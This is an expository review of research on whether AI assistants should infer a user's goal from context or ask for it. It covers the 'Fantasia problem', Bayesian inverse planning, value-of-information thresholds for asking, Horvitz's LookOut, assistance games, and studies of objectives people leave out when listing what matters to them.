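# Inferring human goals from context or asking for them: what AI collaborators can and cannot work out

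## What it means to infer a goal or have it stated

An AI assistant for office work takes a short written request and responds with a document, an analysis or an action. The request rarely contains everything the person has in mind. The assistant can estimate the rest from related material, such as emails, calendar entries and earlier drafts, or the person can state it, either unprompted or in answer to a question.

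Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* that the same request, "summarise this report", may call for different formats depending on whether the person is preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a project. Suppose the report is a forty-page review of a supplier's performance. The person preparing for the meeting has to vote on renewing the contract, and needs half a page with the recommendation, the cost and the points colleagues will dispute. The person drafting a proposal wants figures to cite, with page numbers and caveats, and has little use for the recommendation. The newcomer needs background that the other two would skip: who the supplier is, what the abbreviations stand for and which earlier decisions the review leaves unexplained. A summary written for one of them would be accurate and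 readable but mostly useless to the others.

### Goals, requests and context

A *goal* is the outcome a person wants, including the broader purpose a piece of work serves. The *request* is the words the person uses to ask for something, and it may state only part of the goal. *Context* is everything the system can see besides the request, including documents, messages, transcripts, screen activity, and history.

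Researchers disagree about what a goal is. Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft take their definition from psychology, where goals are mental representations of desired future states. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), a study of what AI systems contribute to the goals of shared work, describes two narrower usages. Some research on human–AI interaction treats the goal as the action the user asks for, such as retrieval, analysis or generation. Tests of language models often break an instruction into a checklist of requirements that a grader can verify one at a time.

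How much an AI collaborator has to infer depends on how we define a goal. If a goal is an action, "summarise this report" states it in full, and all three people have the same goal. A checklist can add that the summary must fit on half a page and give the cost, but it leaves out the vote itself. Defining the goal by its outcome includes the vote but makes the goal harder to score.

*Goal inference* means estimating a goal from the request and the context without asking. *Elicitation* means getting the person to state or confirm it, through a question, a form or a draft to correct. An assistant asked for a summary can infer its purpose from a meeting invitation and write half a page, or it can elicit the purpose by asking what the summary is for. An inherent difficulty with inference, described by Molinaro and colleagues, is that most of the evidence is about the past (documents written, meetings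 attended), while a goal is something the person wants to bring about. A system can therefore explain correctly what someone has been doing all week and still miss what she wants next.

*Underspecification* means that the request and its context lack information needed to do what the person wants. *Ambiguity* means that a request has several readings, each of which the system could carry out in full. If the folder holds two files titled "Report", then "this report" is ambiguous, and the person only has to point to one. If she asks for a summary short enough to read out in her slot on the agenda, and the agenda gives no times, her request has one reading but is underspecified because the length of the slot is missing. The three summaries of the supplier review are a harder case because the words have one plain meaning and only the purpose varies, so a system that checks requests for multiple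 readings would find nothing to ask about.

Whether a request is underspecified depends on its context as well as its words. "Summarise this report" is probably enough when sent from a calendar entry titled "Supplier renewal: decision" with the agenda attached, but not when pasted with the report into an empty chat window. More context doesn't always make the purpose clearer. Suppose the woman with the vote on Thursday also has a proposal due on Friday, and the files for both are open. The context now supports two purposes about equally well. An assistant that had seen only the calendar entry would have been sure the summary was for the vote, and might have been wrong.

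### From the task up to its purpose

She wants the summary so that she can follow the discussion, vote sensibly on the contract and, in turn, have reliable deliveries next year. Asking why she wants each thing leads to the next goal, and asking how she will achieve it leads back towards the half-page summary. Molinaro and colleagues take this why-and-how structure from action identification theory, a psychological account of how people understand the same behaviour at several levels of abstraction. They add that goals form a network more than a ladder. Several routes may lead to one goal, and a step towards one goal may set back another. For example, if the summary is frank enough to help her vote, she may be unable to forward it to a supplier she still has to work with.

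Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes similar layers. *Immediate desires* are what the person wants from this exchange, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want its content rewritten. *Final goals* are the objectives behind the request. A programmer who asks for a fix to one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. *Background desiderata* are standards the person might not mention even if asked about final goals, such as staying in the programming language already in use.

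Those unmentioned standards are an argument for inference, because an AI collaborator would find them by glancing at the existing code but not by asking about goals.

An assistant has less evidence about a person's broader goals than about the details of a task, and a wrong guess about those goals intrudes more on the person's own decisions. Few people would mind if an assistant worked out for itself that a summary of a contract should be half a page long. But if it concluded that the contract ought to lapse and slanted the summary to match, it would overstep, however well it understood the purpose of the meeting the summary was for. Anthropic wants Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, and also warns against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants.

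### Guess, assume aloud, or ask

When a system hasn't been told everything it needs, it can guess and hand over the half page without comment. This takes the least effort when the guess is right, but a wrong guess leaves the person to notice the mistake from the output alone. That is hard for the newcomer, who does not yet know what a good briefing on this supplier would contain.

An AI collaborator can also state an assumption and carry on. For example, it can write a half-page summary with a line at the top noting that the summary is for Thursday's vote. The line takes the reader a few seconds to read and gives her a specific assumption to correct, but she can correct it only after the work is done. That hardly matters for a summary, but it matters a great deal for an email that has already gone to the supplier.

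The system can instead start by asking the person a *clarifying question*, which is meant to fill a gap or choose between interpretations. This prevents wasted work but interrupts the person, and it only helps if they have an answer.

Published guidance from AI developers favours stating assumptions or asking questions over silently guessing what the user wants. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives "clean up my desktop" as an example of a task that an assistant might misunderstand, leading it to pursue the wrong objective. The user could mean sorting the files into folders or deleting them. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions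 about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate.

"Where appropriate" leaves it mostly unclear when to ask. Anthropic's condition for asking is "genuine ambiguity", while Molinaro and colleagues say that clarification is particularly important when plausible readings would lead to substantially different commitments or actions. These tests can give different results. It may be truly unclear whether a summary should run to half a page or a full one, yet not worth asking, because a wrong guess would do almost no harm. In the desktop example, even a small doubt deserves a question, because the deleted files may not be recoverable. Decision theory quantifies this trade-off as the *value of information*, which is how much the expected result improves if the person answers before the system acts.

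### The Fantasia problem

A system can choose among these responses only if it detects that something is missing. *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, April 2026), a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that current assistants too often treat the prompt as a full statement of what the user wants. The title refers to the 1940 film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse, as a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to carry water and clean his master's room. He falls asleep, and the broom keeps hauling buckets until the room floods. The paper defines a *Fantasia interaction* as a failure of coordination in which the system commits to one concrete interpretation of a prompt that may be only an early and changing signal of the user's intent.

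The broom illustrates only one part of the argument, underspecification. Mickey knew he wanted a clean room but didn't say when to stop. Jo and colleagues also claim that people often turn to an AI system before they have worked out a goal at all. Their examples are a student who asks for solutions to a problem set when he hasn't understood the concepts, an applicant who asks for a draft of a personal statement before finding the story she wants to tell, and a user who asks for productivity tips but is burnt out.

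They trace this partly to impatience. To say what help they need, people have to think about their own aims and uncertainties, which is tiring, and a chat box makes it easy to skip that and see what comes back. People also misjudge the system. Some assume it will fill in whatever they leave out, while the applicant asks for a draft because it has not occurred to her that the system could help her find the story first. And people cannot put much of what they want into words, though they would recognise it if they saw it.

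On the machine's side, Jo and colleagues blame training that optimises for a good single answer and treats the user's intent as settled before the conversation begins. They think current training only weakly encourages models to ask clarifying questions, though models sometimes do. The product matters too, because a single text box encourages one-shot requests and a subscription makes each further prompt feel free.

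They describe several kinds of harm. In *premature execution*, the system produces the work before the person knows what she wants, so she spends her effort checking and repairing a draft. In *false satisfaction*, the answer feels like progress but doesn't address the underlying problem, as with the productivity tips. In *anchoring*, an early output becomes the reference point for everything after it. For example, someone who is still undecided about the supplier reads the half-page summary first, then organizes her arguments under its headings.

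They propose that the system choose among four actions at each turn: show the person other ways it could help, request missing information, help her form her intent, or, once the intent is clear enough, generate the output. Helping someone form a goal differs from asking for one, because an ordinary clarifying question assumes that the answer already exists. Jo and colleagues object that most machine-learning work makes this assumption, treating users as oracles who know what they want and only need the right prompt to reveal it. If they are right, inferring a goal has the same problem as asking for one, because the emails may not contain a finished goal.

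The paper draws together other people's findings from psychology and interface research, and does not estimate how common Fantasia interactions are. In a qualitative test, Jo and colleagues tried two research methods for training models to interact better, STaR-GATE (2024) and CollabLLM (2025), on realistic scenarios. They judged that both methods concentrate on what the user meant or preferred and give too little help with thinking the task through. This judgement does not necessarily apply to the commercial assistants of late 2026.

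The examples also depend on a view of what is good for the user. A student who wants the problem set finished tonight may have a clear goal that his teacher dislikes. Anthropic's document partly allows for this. It accepts the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection, and notes that someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Jo and colleagues partly agree when they discuss programmers who want working code and do not care why it works. They write that this preference can be reasonable at first but may backfire when bugs appear. A system cannot tell from the prompt alone whether the student is in a hurry or confused, which is a fair reason to ask him but does not justify deciding for him that he wants a tutorial.

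### Where the missing part should come from

Researchers disagree about how AI systems should get the information that prompts leave out. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting it by observing the user. People often give language models underspecified prompts and then have to repeat themselves, so building a shared context is largely left to the user. Human colleagues avoid most of this because they have *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that both sides know they share. Clarifying questions and remembered chats can supply some of it, but they miss everything else the person does at the computer. The proposed system uses material such as screenshots to build a user model, which is a description of a person that software assembles from data about them. The model consists of statements about the user, each with a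 confidence score. With such a system, for example, a person who asks about the methods of a paper she was reading minutes ago should not have to quote it.

Tankelevitch and Rintel (2026) argue in *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration* that goals should be stated explicitly. As AI systems do more of the production, they argue, human effort moves to planning, orchestration and evaluation, all of which depend on goals. Yet in most tools for knowledge work the goal is implicit, missing or confused with the output. Their review of commercial products found support for tracking goals but not for articulating them. They want the goal to be a "first-class abstraction", a term from programming that they use to mean an object in its own right which drives the work. Using meetings as their test case, they maintain that stating a goal early brings disproportionate benefits later,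 for both people and AI agents. On this view, even if a system inferred every goal perfectly, the person would miss out on the thinking that stating a goal requires.

Molinaro and colleagues argue that inference alone cannot settle what someone wants to pursue, because the person's priorities and constraints may not be visible to the system. The person's own account is also limited, since it tends to reflect whatever comes readily to mind. They therefore propose that the software should gather evidence and suggest candidate goals, and that people should revise and endorse the ones that guide its assistance. In workplaces, these goals would be kept in a lasting store. Tankelevitch and Rintel also co-wrote this proposal, so it is better read as a development of their position than as independent support for it.

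Molinaro and colleagues are closer to the researchers who build user models than they seem, because Shaikh and colleagues also let users edit or delete what the system has concluded about them. The two groups differ on conclusions that nobody has reviewed. Shaikh and colleagues' assistant can act on one if its confidence is high enough, whereas Molinaro and colleagues hold that a goal inferred from behaviour should not automatically count for as much as one the person has endorsed.

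## The theory of inferring goals and of when to ask

Shaikh and colleagues propose an assistant that acts once it is confident enough. To build one, a designer needs a way to compute that confidence and a rule for how much is enough. Probability theory and decision theory offered both well before language models existed. Working through them also shows which parts of the job depend on evidence and which depend on assumptions about people.

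### Working back from actions to goals

*Inverse planning* means working back from what someone did to the goals that would explain it, assuming that she was acting sensibly towards some goal. It reverses ordinary planning, which means working out what to do to reach a known goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman who is walking down a street when she stops, turns and runs the other way. An observer could explain this by inferring that she changed her mind about where she was going, or that she had just posted a letter and was rushing to her next errand.

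Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation. For a goal $g$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(g\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(E\mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The *prior* $P(g)$ is the probability of the goal before considering the evidence. The *likelihood* $P(E\mid g)$ is the probability of finding that evidence if the person has that goal. The *posterior* $P(g\mid E)$ is the probability of the goal given the evidence. The denominator adds up the prior times the likelihood for every goal on the list, which makes the posteriors sum to one.

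Suppose that, in a made-up company, half of the requests to summarise the supplier report come from people preparing for a meeting, 30% from people drafting a proposal and 20% from people joining a project. The system then finds a calendar entry for a discussion of the supplier. Of the people preparing for a meeting, 60% would have such an entry, compared with 20% of those drafting a proposal and 10% of those joining a project.

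| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the calendar entry | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Proposal | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Onboarding | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. People with any of the three goals would open the report, so her opening it doesn't change the probabilities. A system could read thousands of messages that are equally likely under every goal and learn nothing about her purpose.

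The same calculation shows how far a second open project lowers the system's confidence. Suppose she also has a draft proposal open, and the probability of this is 0.2 if her goal is the meeting, 0.7 if it is the proposal and 0.1 if it is onboarding. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know the goal, the probability of the meeting drops to 0.58 and that of the proposal rises to 0.40.

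In inverse planning, the likelihoods come from a model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that a person tends to pick the action that serves her goal best, but sometimes slips:

$$P(a\mid g)=\frac{e^{\beta V(a,g)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta V(a',g)}}$$

Here $V(a,g)$ is how well action $a$ serves goal $g$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose someone preparing for the vote can open either the cost annex or the chapter on the supplier's history, and the annex is worth one point more to her. She opens the annex 73% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, and 95% of the time if $\beta$ is 3. If she opens the history chapter instead, a system that assumes $\beta$ is 3 will treat this as strong evidence that she has a different goal, while one that assumes $\beta$ is 1 will allow for curiosity or a stray click. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues,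 2025) calls this model an oversimplification, since people can be biased, short-sighted or unaware of what they really want.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through simple mazes with three labelled goals and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. If the dot went round a wall when it could have gone through a gap, participants rated the goal beyond the gap as less likely. Their average ratings correlated at 0.97 with a version of the model in which the goal could change along the way, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal.

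A much cruder rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, scored 0.96. In a second experiment, participants saw the whole path and then judged what the goal had been at earlier points. The changing-goal model scored 0.95, the crude rule 0.91 and the fixed-goal model 0.57.

These correlations measure agreement with human observers, who saw the entire maze and knew all the possible goals. They don't measure whether anyone can infer an office worker's purpose from her files. The crude rule did well in the mazes, and its office equivalent, assuming that a request concerns the file the person opened last, may often work too. In the mazes, the rule failed mainly when the latest step fitted two goals and only the earlier path distinguished them.

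### When a question is worth its cost

At a posterior of 0.79, whether the system should write the half-page summary or ask what it is for depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much a question would inconvenience the user.

Let a right guess be worth 1 and a wrong guess cost $L$, and let $p$ be the probability of the best guess. If the system acts now, the expected result is $p-(1-p)L$. If it asks first, it pays a cost $c$ for the interruption, and, provided the answer is reliable, it then gets the task right, for a result of $1-c$. Asking is better when

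$$1-c>p-(1-p)L,\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad(1-p)(1+L)>c$$

The left-hand side is the value of information in this example. The term $1-p$ is the chance of being wrong, and $1+L$ is the difference between a right guess and a wrong one.

Suppose $c$ is 0.3. If a wrong summary would just be thrown away, $L$ is 0 and the value of the question is 0.21, so the system should act. If a wrong summary would leave her unprepared for the vote, $L$ is 1 and the value is 0.42, so the system should ask, even though its evidence and confidence are the same as in the first case. For an email that goes straight to the supplier, $L$ might be 10, and then the system should ask unless it is more than 97% sure.

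In general, the system should act only when $p$ is at least $1-c/(1+L)$, which gives 0.70, 0.85 and 0.97 for these three cases. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore be too high for drafts or too low for emails.

The same rule also measures the value of context. Before the system found the calendar entry, $p$ was 0.5 and asking was worth 0.5 even for a throwaway draft, so the entry saved her an interruption. The open draft proposal makes interrupting her worthwhile again, because it lowers $p$ to 0.58 and raises the value of asking to 0.42.

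Stating an assumption helps because it lowers $L$. If a line at the top of the summary lets her spot a wrong guess quickly, cutting $L$ from 1 to 0.3, the value of asking falls to 0.27 and the system can go ahead without asking.

A question is valuable only if the answer would change what the system does. If the meeting and the proposal called for the same summary, a question that perfectly distinguished them would have no value, so a training reward based purely on information gain can favour useless questions. The answer also has to be accurate enough. If it is right with probability $q$, the condition for asking becomes $(q-p)(1+L)>c$. With $q$ at 0.9 and $L$ at 1, the value of asking drops from 0.42 to 0.22, which is below $c$. Experiments have to determine whether people can answer that reliably.

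### An email assistant from 1999

Eric Horvitz applied this reasoning to office software in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that helped people turn emails into appointments. LookOut was a *proactive assistant*, meaning that it offered help or acted without waiting for a request. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz's team initially trained the classifier on about a thousand messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

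Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the user has the goal and whether the system acts. Acting is the better choice above a threshold probability $p^*$, which he finds by setting the expected values of acting and not acting equal. If $b$ is how much better off she is with help she wants, and $h$ is how much worse off she is with help she doesn't want, the solution is

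$$p^*=\frac{h}{h+b}$$

If unwanted help does as much harm as wanted help does good, the system should act when the probability that the user wants help is above 50%. This threshold is higher when the user is deep in another task, because unwanted help is worse then, and lower when the user is in a rush, because missing help is worse.

Asking is a third option. A question usually annoys her less than an unwanted action, but it is not as good as simply doing what she wanted. The scale therefore has two thresholds. The AI does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Under the simpler rule in the previous section, the AI never does nothing, because the person there has already asked for a summary and doing nothing would fail her.

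Several of Horvitz's twelve principles reduce the harm of a wrong guess. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week instead of picking a day. If a user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for help when messages were longer, so LookOut timed its offers by message length. Users could set the two thresholds themselves, so they did not have to assign numerical values to outcomes.

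LookOut had an easy version of the problem because it only had to infer whether the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz gives no figures for how often it guessed right, so the paper is better evidence for the reasoning behind LookOut than for how well it worked.

### Assistance games

People who want help take their helper into account when they act, whereas inverse planning assumes they act as though nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is built around this difference. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a *reward function*, which scores every possible outcome, from someone's behaviour. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior, also known to the person, over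 possible reward functions and updates it as they both act. Researchers now call this kind of game an *assistance game*.

A robot can share a person's reward without copying her desires. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Sharing the reward also gives the person a reason to be informative, since a robot that understands her is more useful to her. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" to this incentive.

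In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially regards every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Considering only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that assumed she was choosing this way would infer from two staples only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. It would act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

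Her best strategy is therefore to make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, although if she were acting alone, that would be best only when $\theta$ is exactly one half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that simply collected the most reward. The "person" was an algorithm, so the experiment shows that teaching helps but doesn't show that real users do it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) simulates a kitchen in which the person sometimes does nothing for a turn, because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot about the recipe.

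Someone who adds "for Thursday's vote" to her request is doing the same kind of thing. She takes a moment to help the system understand her, and that improves everything the system does next. A system that infers her goal from her emails doesn't get this help, because she wrote them for colleagues who already knew what the vote was about.

The theory assumes that the person knows her objective and that it stays fixed throughout the game. Jo and colleagues' student, who asks for solutions before he understands the problem, has no such objective to teach. The optimal strategies also require the two players to coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible in practice. Without that coordination, a robot that expects ordinary behaviour may misread a person who is trying to teach it.

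### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, and the field has had to deal with ambiguity ever since, because many reward functions are usually consistent with what a person did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the early methods as finding the set of consistent reward functions and then using a rule of thumb to pick one. Baker and colleagues note that infinitely many goals could likewise explain any behaviour, and that complicated goals can always fit better because a long enough chain of subgoals will trace any path.

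Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every score in a reward function doesn't change which outcomes the person prefers. More varied evidence can resolve some of the rest. A woman who turns straight to the costs in the supplier review might be preparing to vote at a meeting or building next year's budget. If the meeting is cancelled and she keeps reading, the budget becomes more likely. In principle, an observer could identify the goal of someone who acts optimally by watching them in enough different situations. An experimenter can create those situations by redesigning a maze, but an assistant has to wait for them to come up, so asking her would usually be quicker.

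The more serious problem arises when people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function $R$, which captures what she wants, and a planner $p$, which covers everything that leads from her wants to her actions, including biases and lapses. An observer sees only her behaviour $\pi$, where $\pi=p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can produce $\pi$ regardless of the reward.

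Suppose she has postponed reading the supplier review three times. She may be rational and have more important work, in which case the assistant should move the review down her list. Or she may be procrastinating and would be grateful for a push, so it should move the review to the top. The records also fit the absurd explanation that she wants to read it more than anything and systematically does the opposite of what she wants.

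Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation, so more data can't help. An assistant that could predict every click would still not know which were mistakes.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails too, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. One of the shortest explanations of a person's behavior is that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. They conjecture, on qualitative grounds, that a realistic explanation is longer, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects her, which takes a lot of information. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any realistic explanation also gives one of nearly the same length in which she wants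 the opposite. The whole result depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one any explanation can be short.

Most of this is harmless for an assistant choosing among three summaries, because a designer can assume that users are not trying to work against their own goals. The result matters when either a preference or a mistake could plausibly explain what someone does, as with the postponed review, or with a manager who accepts every invitation and complains about having no time.

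Asking doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because an answer is also behaviour. "I do want to read it" counts as evidence only if we assume that people's statements about their goals are usually informative. That assumption is much more natural than any we could make about what three postponements mean.

### Evidence about the past

Bayes' rule as given above ranks goals by how well they explain existing evidence. It therefore does not account for the gap that Molinaro and colleagues point out between records of past work and what a person wants next, which may be a goal she formed this morning.

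The changing-goal model in the maze experiments partly fixes this by including a probability that the person switches goals after each action. If that probability is zero, all her past actions count, and if it is one, only the latest does. In the summary example, suppose there is an even chance that she has changed goals since the calendar entry, and that her new goal follows the original priors. The probability of the meeting then falls from 0.79 to 0.64. A question is now worth 0.36, enough to justify asking even when a wrong draft carries no penalty. The system is rightly less confident when its evidence is stale, but it can't work out the new goal from that evidence.

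Molinaro and colleagues' argument applies best to finished documents, sent messages and screen activity. Calendars, agendas, task lists and project plans describe things that haven't happened yet, but they do so because somebody wrote down an intention, which makes them closer to goal statements than to traces of behaviour. Even then, a calendar entry may give the event without the purpose. "Supplier renewal: decision" shows that she will be voting, but not whether she wants arguments for keeping the contract.

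It is hard to measure how much inference loses in this way. Molinaro and colleagues note that data with verified goals are rare, and that people's own reports are an imperfect reference when their goals are incomplete or still changing. They suggest using people's corrections to proposed goals as evidence of how good the inference was.

### Goals missing from the list

The three posteriors for the summary sum to one whether or not her real goal is among them. If she wanted the summary because her manager had asked her to draft a formal complaint to the supplier, the system would still report 79% for the meeting. A poor fit may not show up in the result either, because the posteriors would be exactly the same if every likelihood in the table were a hundred times smaller.

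Ma and colleagues add a catch-all called the "Unspecified Goal". A language model estimates how likely a person's words would be under each listed goal, and how likely they would be from someone with no stated goal. If the list contains cocoa and noodles and she says "I'd like something refreshing", the catch-all gets the highest likelihood, and the system proposes new goals. This works when the evidence fits the listed goals badly. It would miss the complaint, because a calendar entry about the supplier fits a meeting well.

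*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, drops the requirement that a designer list the possible goals in advance. The person has a set of goals that can grow and change. For example, "buy cake ingredients" may become "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", and the set may gain "don't buy dairy" when the system asks about other considerations. Questions are among the system's possible actions, so it weighs the drawbacks of asking against the benefit of a better decision. This describes the open-ended problem more accurately, but the system still has to come up with the right candidate goal or ask a question that brings it out.

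If the AI hasn't considered her real goal, its question may leave that goal out too. "Is this for the meeting or the proposal?" offers her two wrong answers when it is for the complaint, and if she is busy she may choose the nearer one. The rule for when to ask then overstates the value of the question, because it assumes her answer will be reliable. "What is this for?" lets her mention the complaint, although it takes her longer to answer.

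### What good priors can and cannot settle

People usually infer one another's goals well enough, so it must be possible despite these difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this reply. They note that people often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational, and that behaviour alone could not have produced this agreement. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. A system with the same assumptions could rule out the self-defeating reader. Language models may supply many of these assumptions, and Ma and colleagues use these models partly for their common-sense knowledge of people.

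This reply successfully defends goal inference in ordinary cases. It helps least with people who are unusual or undecided, or whose colleagues would disagree about them. A prior describes people in general, and the more strongly it favors common goals, the more evidence it takes to infer an uncommon one. If 95% of requests like hers came before meetings, the complaint would be the better guess only if the evidence were more than 19 times as likely under that goal as under the meeting.

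People's shared assumptions about behaviour also have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and sometimes changed their minds. Colleagues might easily disagree about whether the woman with the unread review is setting priorities or procrastinating.

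A prior can also be wrong without the system detecting it. The rule for asking depends on *calibration*, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If guesses made with 79% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the real value of asking about a throwaway draft is 0.40, not 0.21, and the system is skipping questions it should ask. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a mistaken model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

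A system that knows which purposes are common also has to estimate $L$. The type of task helps somewhat, since a draft is easy to discard but a sent email is hard to take back. But whether the wrong half page wastes a minute of her time or loses her the vote depends on how she means to use it, which is part of what the system was trying to infer.

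## Whether people can say what they want

The woman who asked for the summary is better placed than any system reading her calendar to say how she will use it, so asking her seems a natural way to reduce the uncertainty that inference leaves. The rule for when to ask depends on $q$, the probability that her answer is right, which the earlier example assumed to be 0.9. Studies of people suggest that their answers, though usually true, leave out a good deal.

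### Objectives that people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. Participants then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of about thirty, and matched their own entries to the ones they had ticked. This separated the objectives they had thought of unaided from those they only recognised on the master list. A broad entry could match several narrower items, which made people's own lists look more complete.

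All the participants were business students. In the first two studies, they considered the choice of an MBA programme, which they had already made. In the third, they were choosing a summer internship at the time. They had a week to think about their objectives, received a reminder halfway through, and were encouraged to consult other people.

| Decision | Usable sample | Objectives ticked | Listed unaided | Only recognised | Share omitted |
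|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA, full-time students | 62 of 84 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 56% |
| MBA, executive students | 70 of 102 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Summer internship | 28 of 33 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

The abstract puts the omitted share at "nearly half", but these averages come to slightly more than half.

People were somewhat more likely to list the objectives they cared about most, but they still missed some of them. In the first study, participants left out an average of 1.4 of their top five objectives, and 10% left out the most important one. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35% had left out their most important objective. The internship students rated the objectives they had left out at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

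Bond and colleagues did not find that participants who wrote the least recognised the most later, a pattern they should have seen if people had simply been lazy when writing their lists. The high importance ratings suggest that participants did not tick extra items just to seem thorough. A decoy in the third study, "allows me to mentor other employees", provides some further evidence, as it received only 2.9 out of 9. However, the researchers inserted it at the rating stage and nobody had ticked it, so its low score shows that people rated carefully but doesn't show whether they had ticked items carefully.

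A case from business gave a similar result. In 1995 Keeney began helping Seagate, a disk-drive maker, work out the objectives of its new software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about customers, shareholders and other groups in turn, and sent each executive a written list to amend. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed as a group that it described what the company wanted. On average, each executive had contributed 36% of it. Agreeing to a company's list is a looser test than ticking one's own objectives, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the students'.

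*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) identifies two reasons people fail to state all their objectives. They do not consider a broad enough range of relevant objectives, and they do not think deeply enough within that range to state each one.

An assistant should therefore treat a person's silence about an objective as only weak evidence that they don't care about it. Suppose the assistant thinks there is an even chance that the woman cares about staying on good terms with the supplier. It asks what matters to her, and she doesn't mention the relationship. If people omit 53% of what matters to them and never list things that don't, the probability that she cares about it falls only from 0.50 to about 0.35. A system that took her answer as complete would drop the objective.

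The studies also suggest that an AI may be able to infer some objectives from context. Seagate executives often mentioned objectives that other executives had forgotten, so colleagues' messages may contain objectives that a person would endorse but not think of. However, Bond and colleagues did not test whether listing more objectives leads to better decisions, and choosing a business school involves far more objectives than most office requests do.

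### Needs that people cannot yet put into words

The business students could not list everything they wanted, though they recognised what they had left out once they saw it. Librarians have long dealt with people who have the same difficulty. Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) draws on interviews with librarians and information specialists to describe four stages of a question. It starts as a *visceral need*, a sense that something is missing which the person may be unable to express. It becomes a *conscious need*, which she can describe only in a rambling way, and then a *formalised need*, which she can state clearly. The question she finally puts to the library is a *compromised need*, shaped by what she thinks the library can provide.

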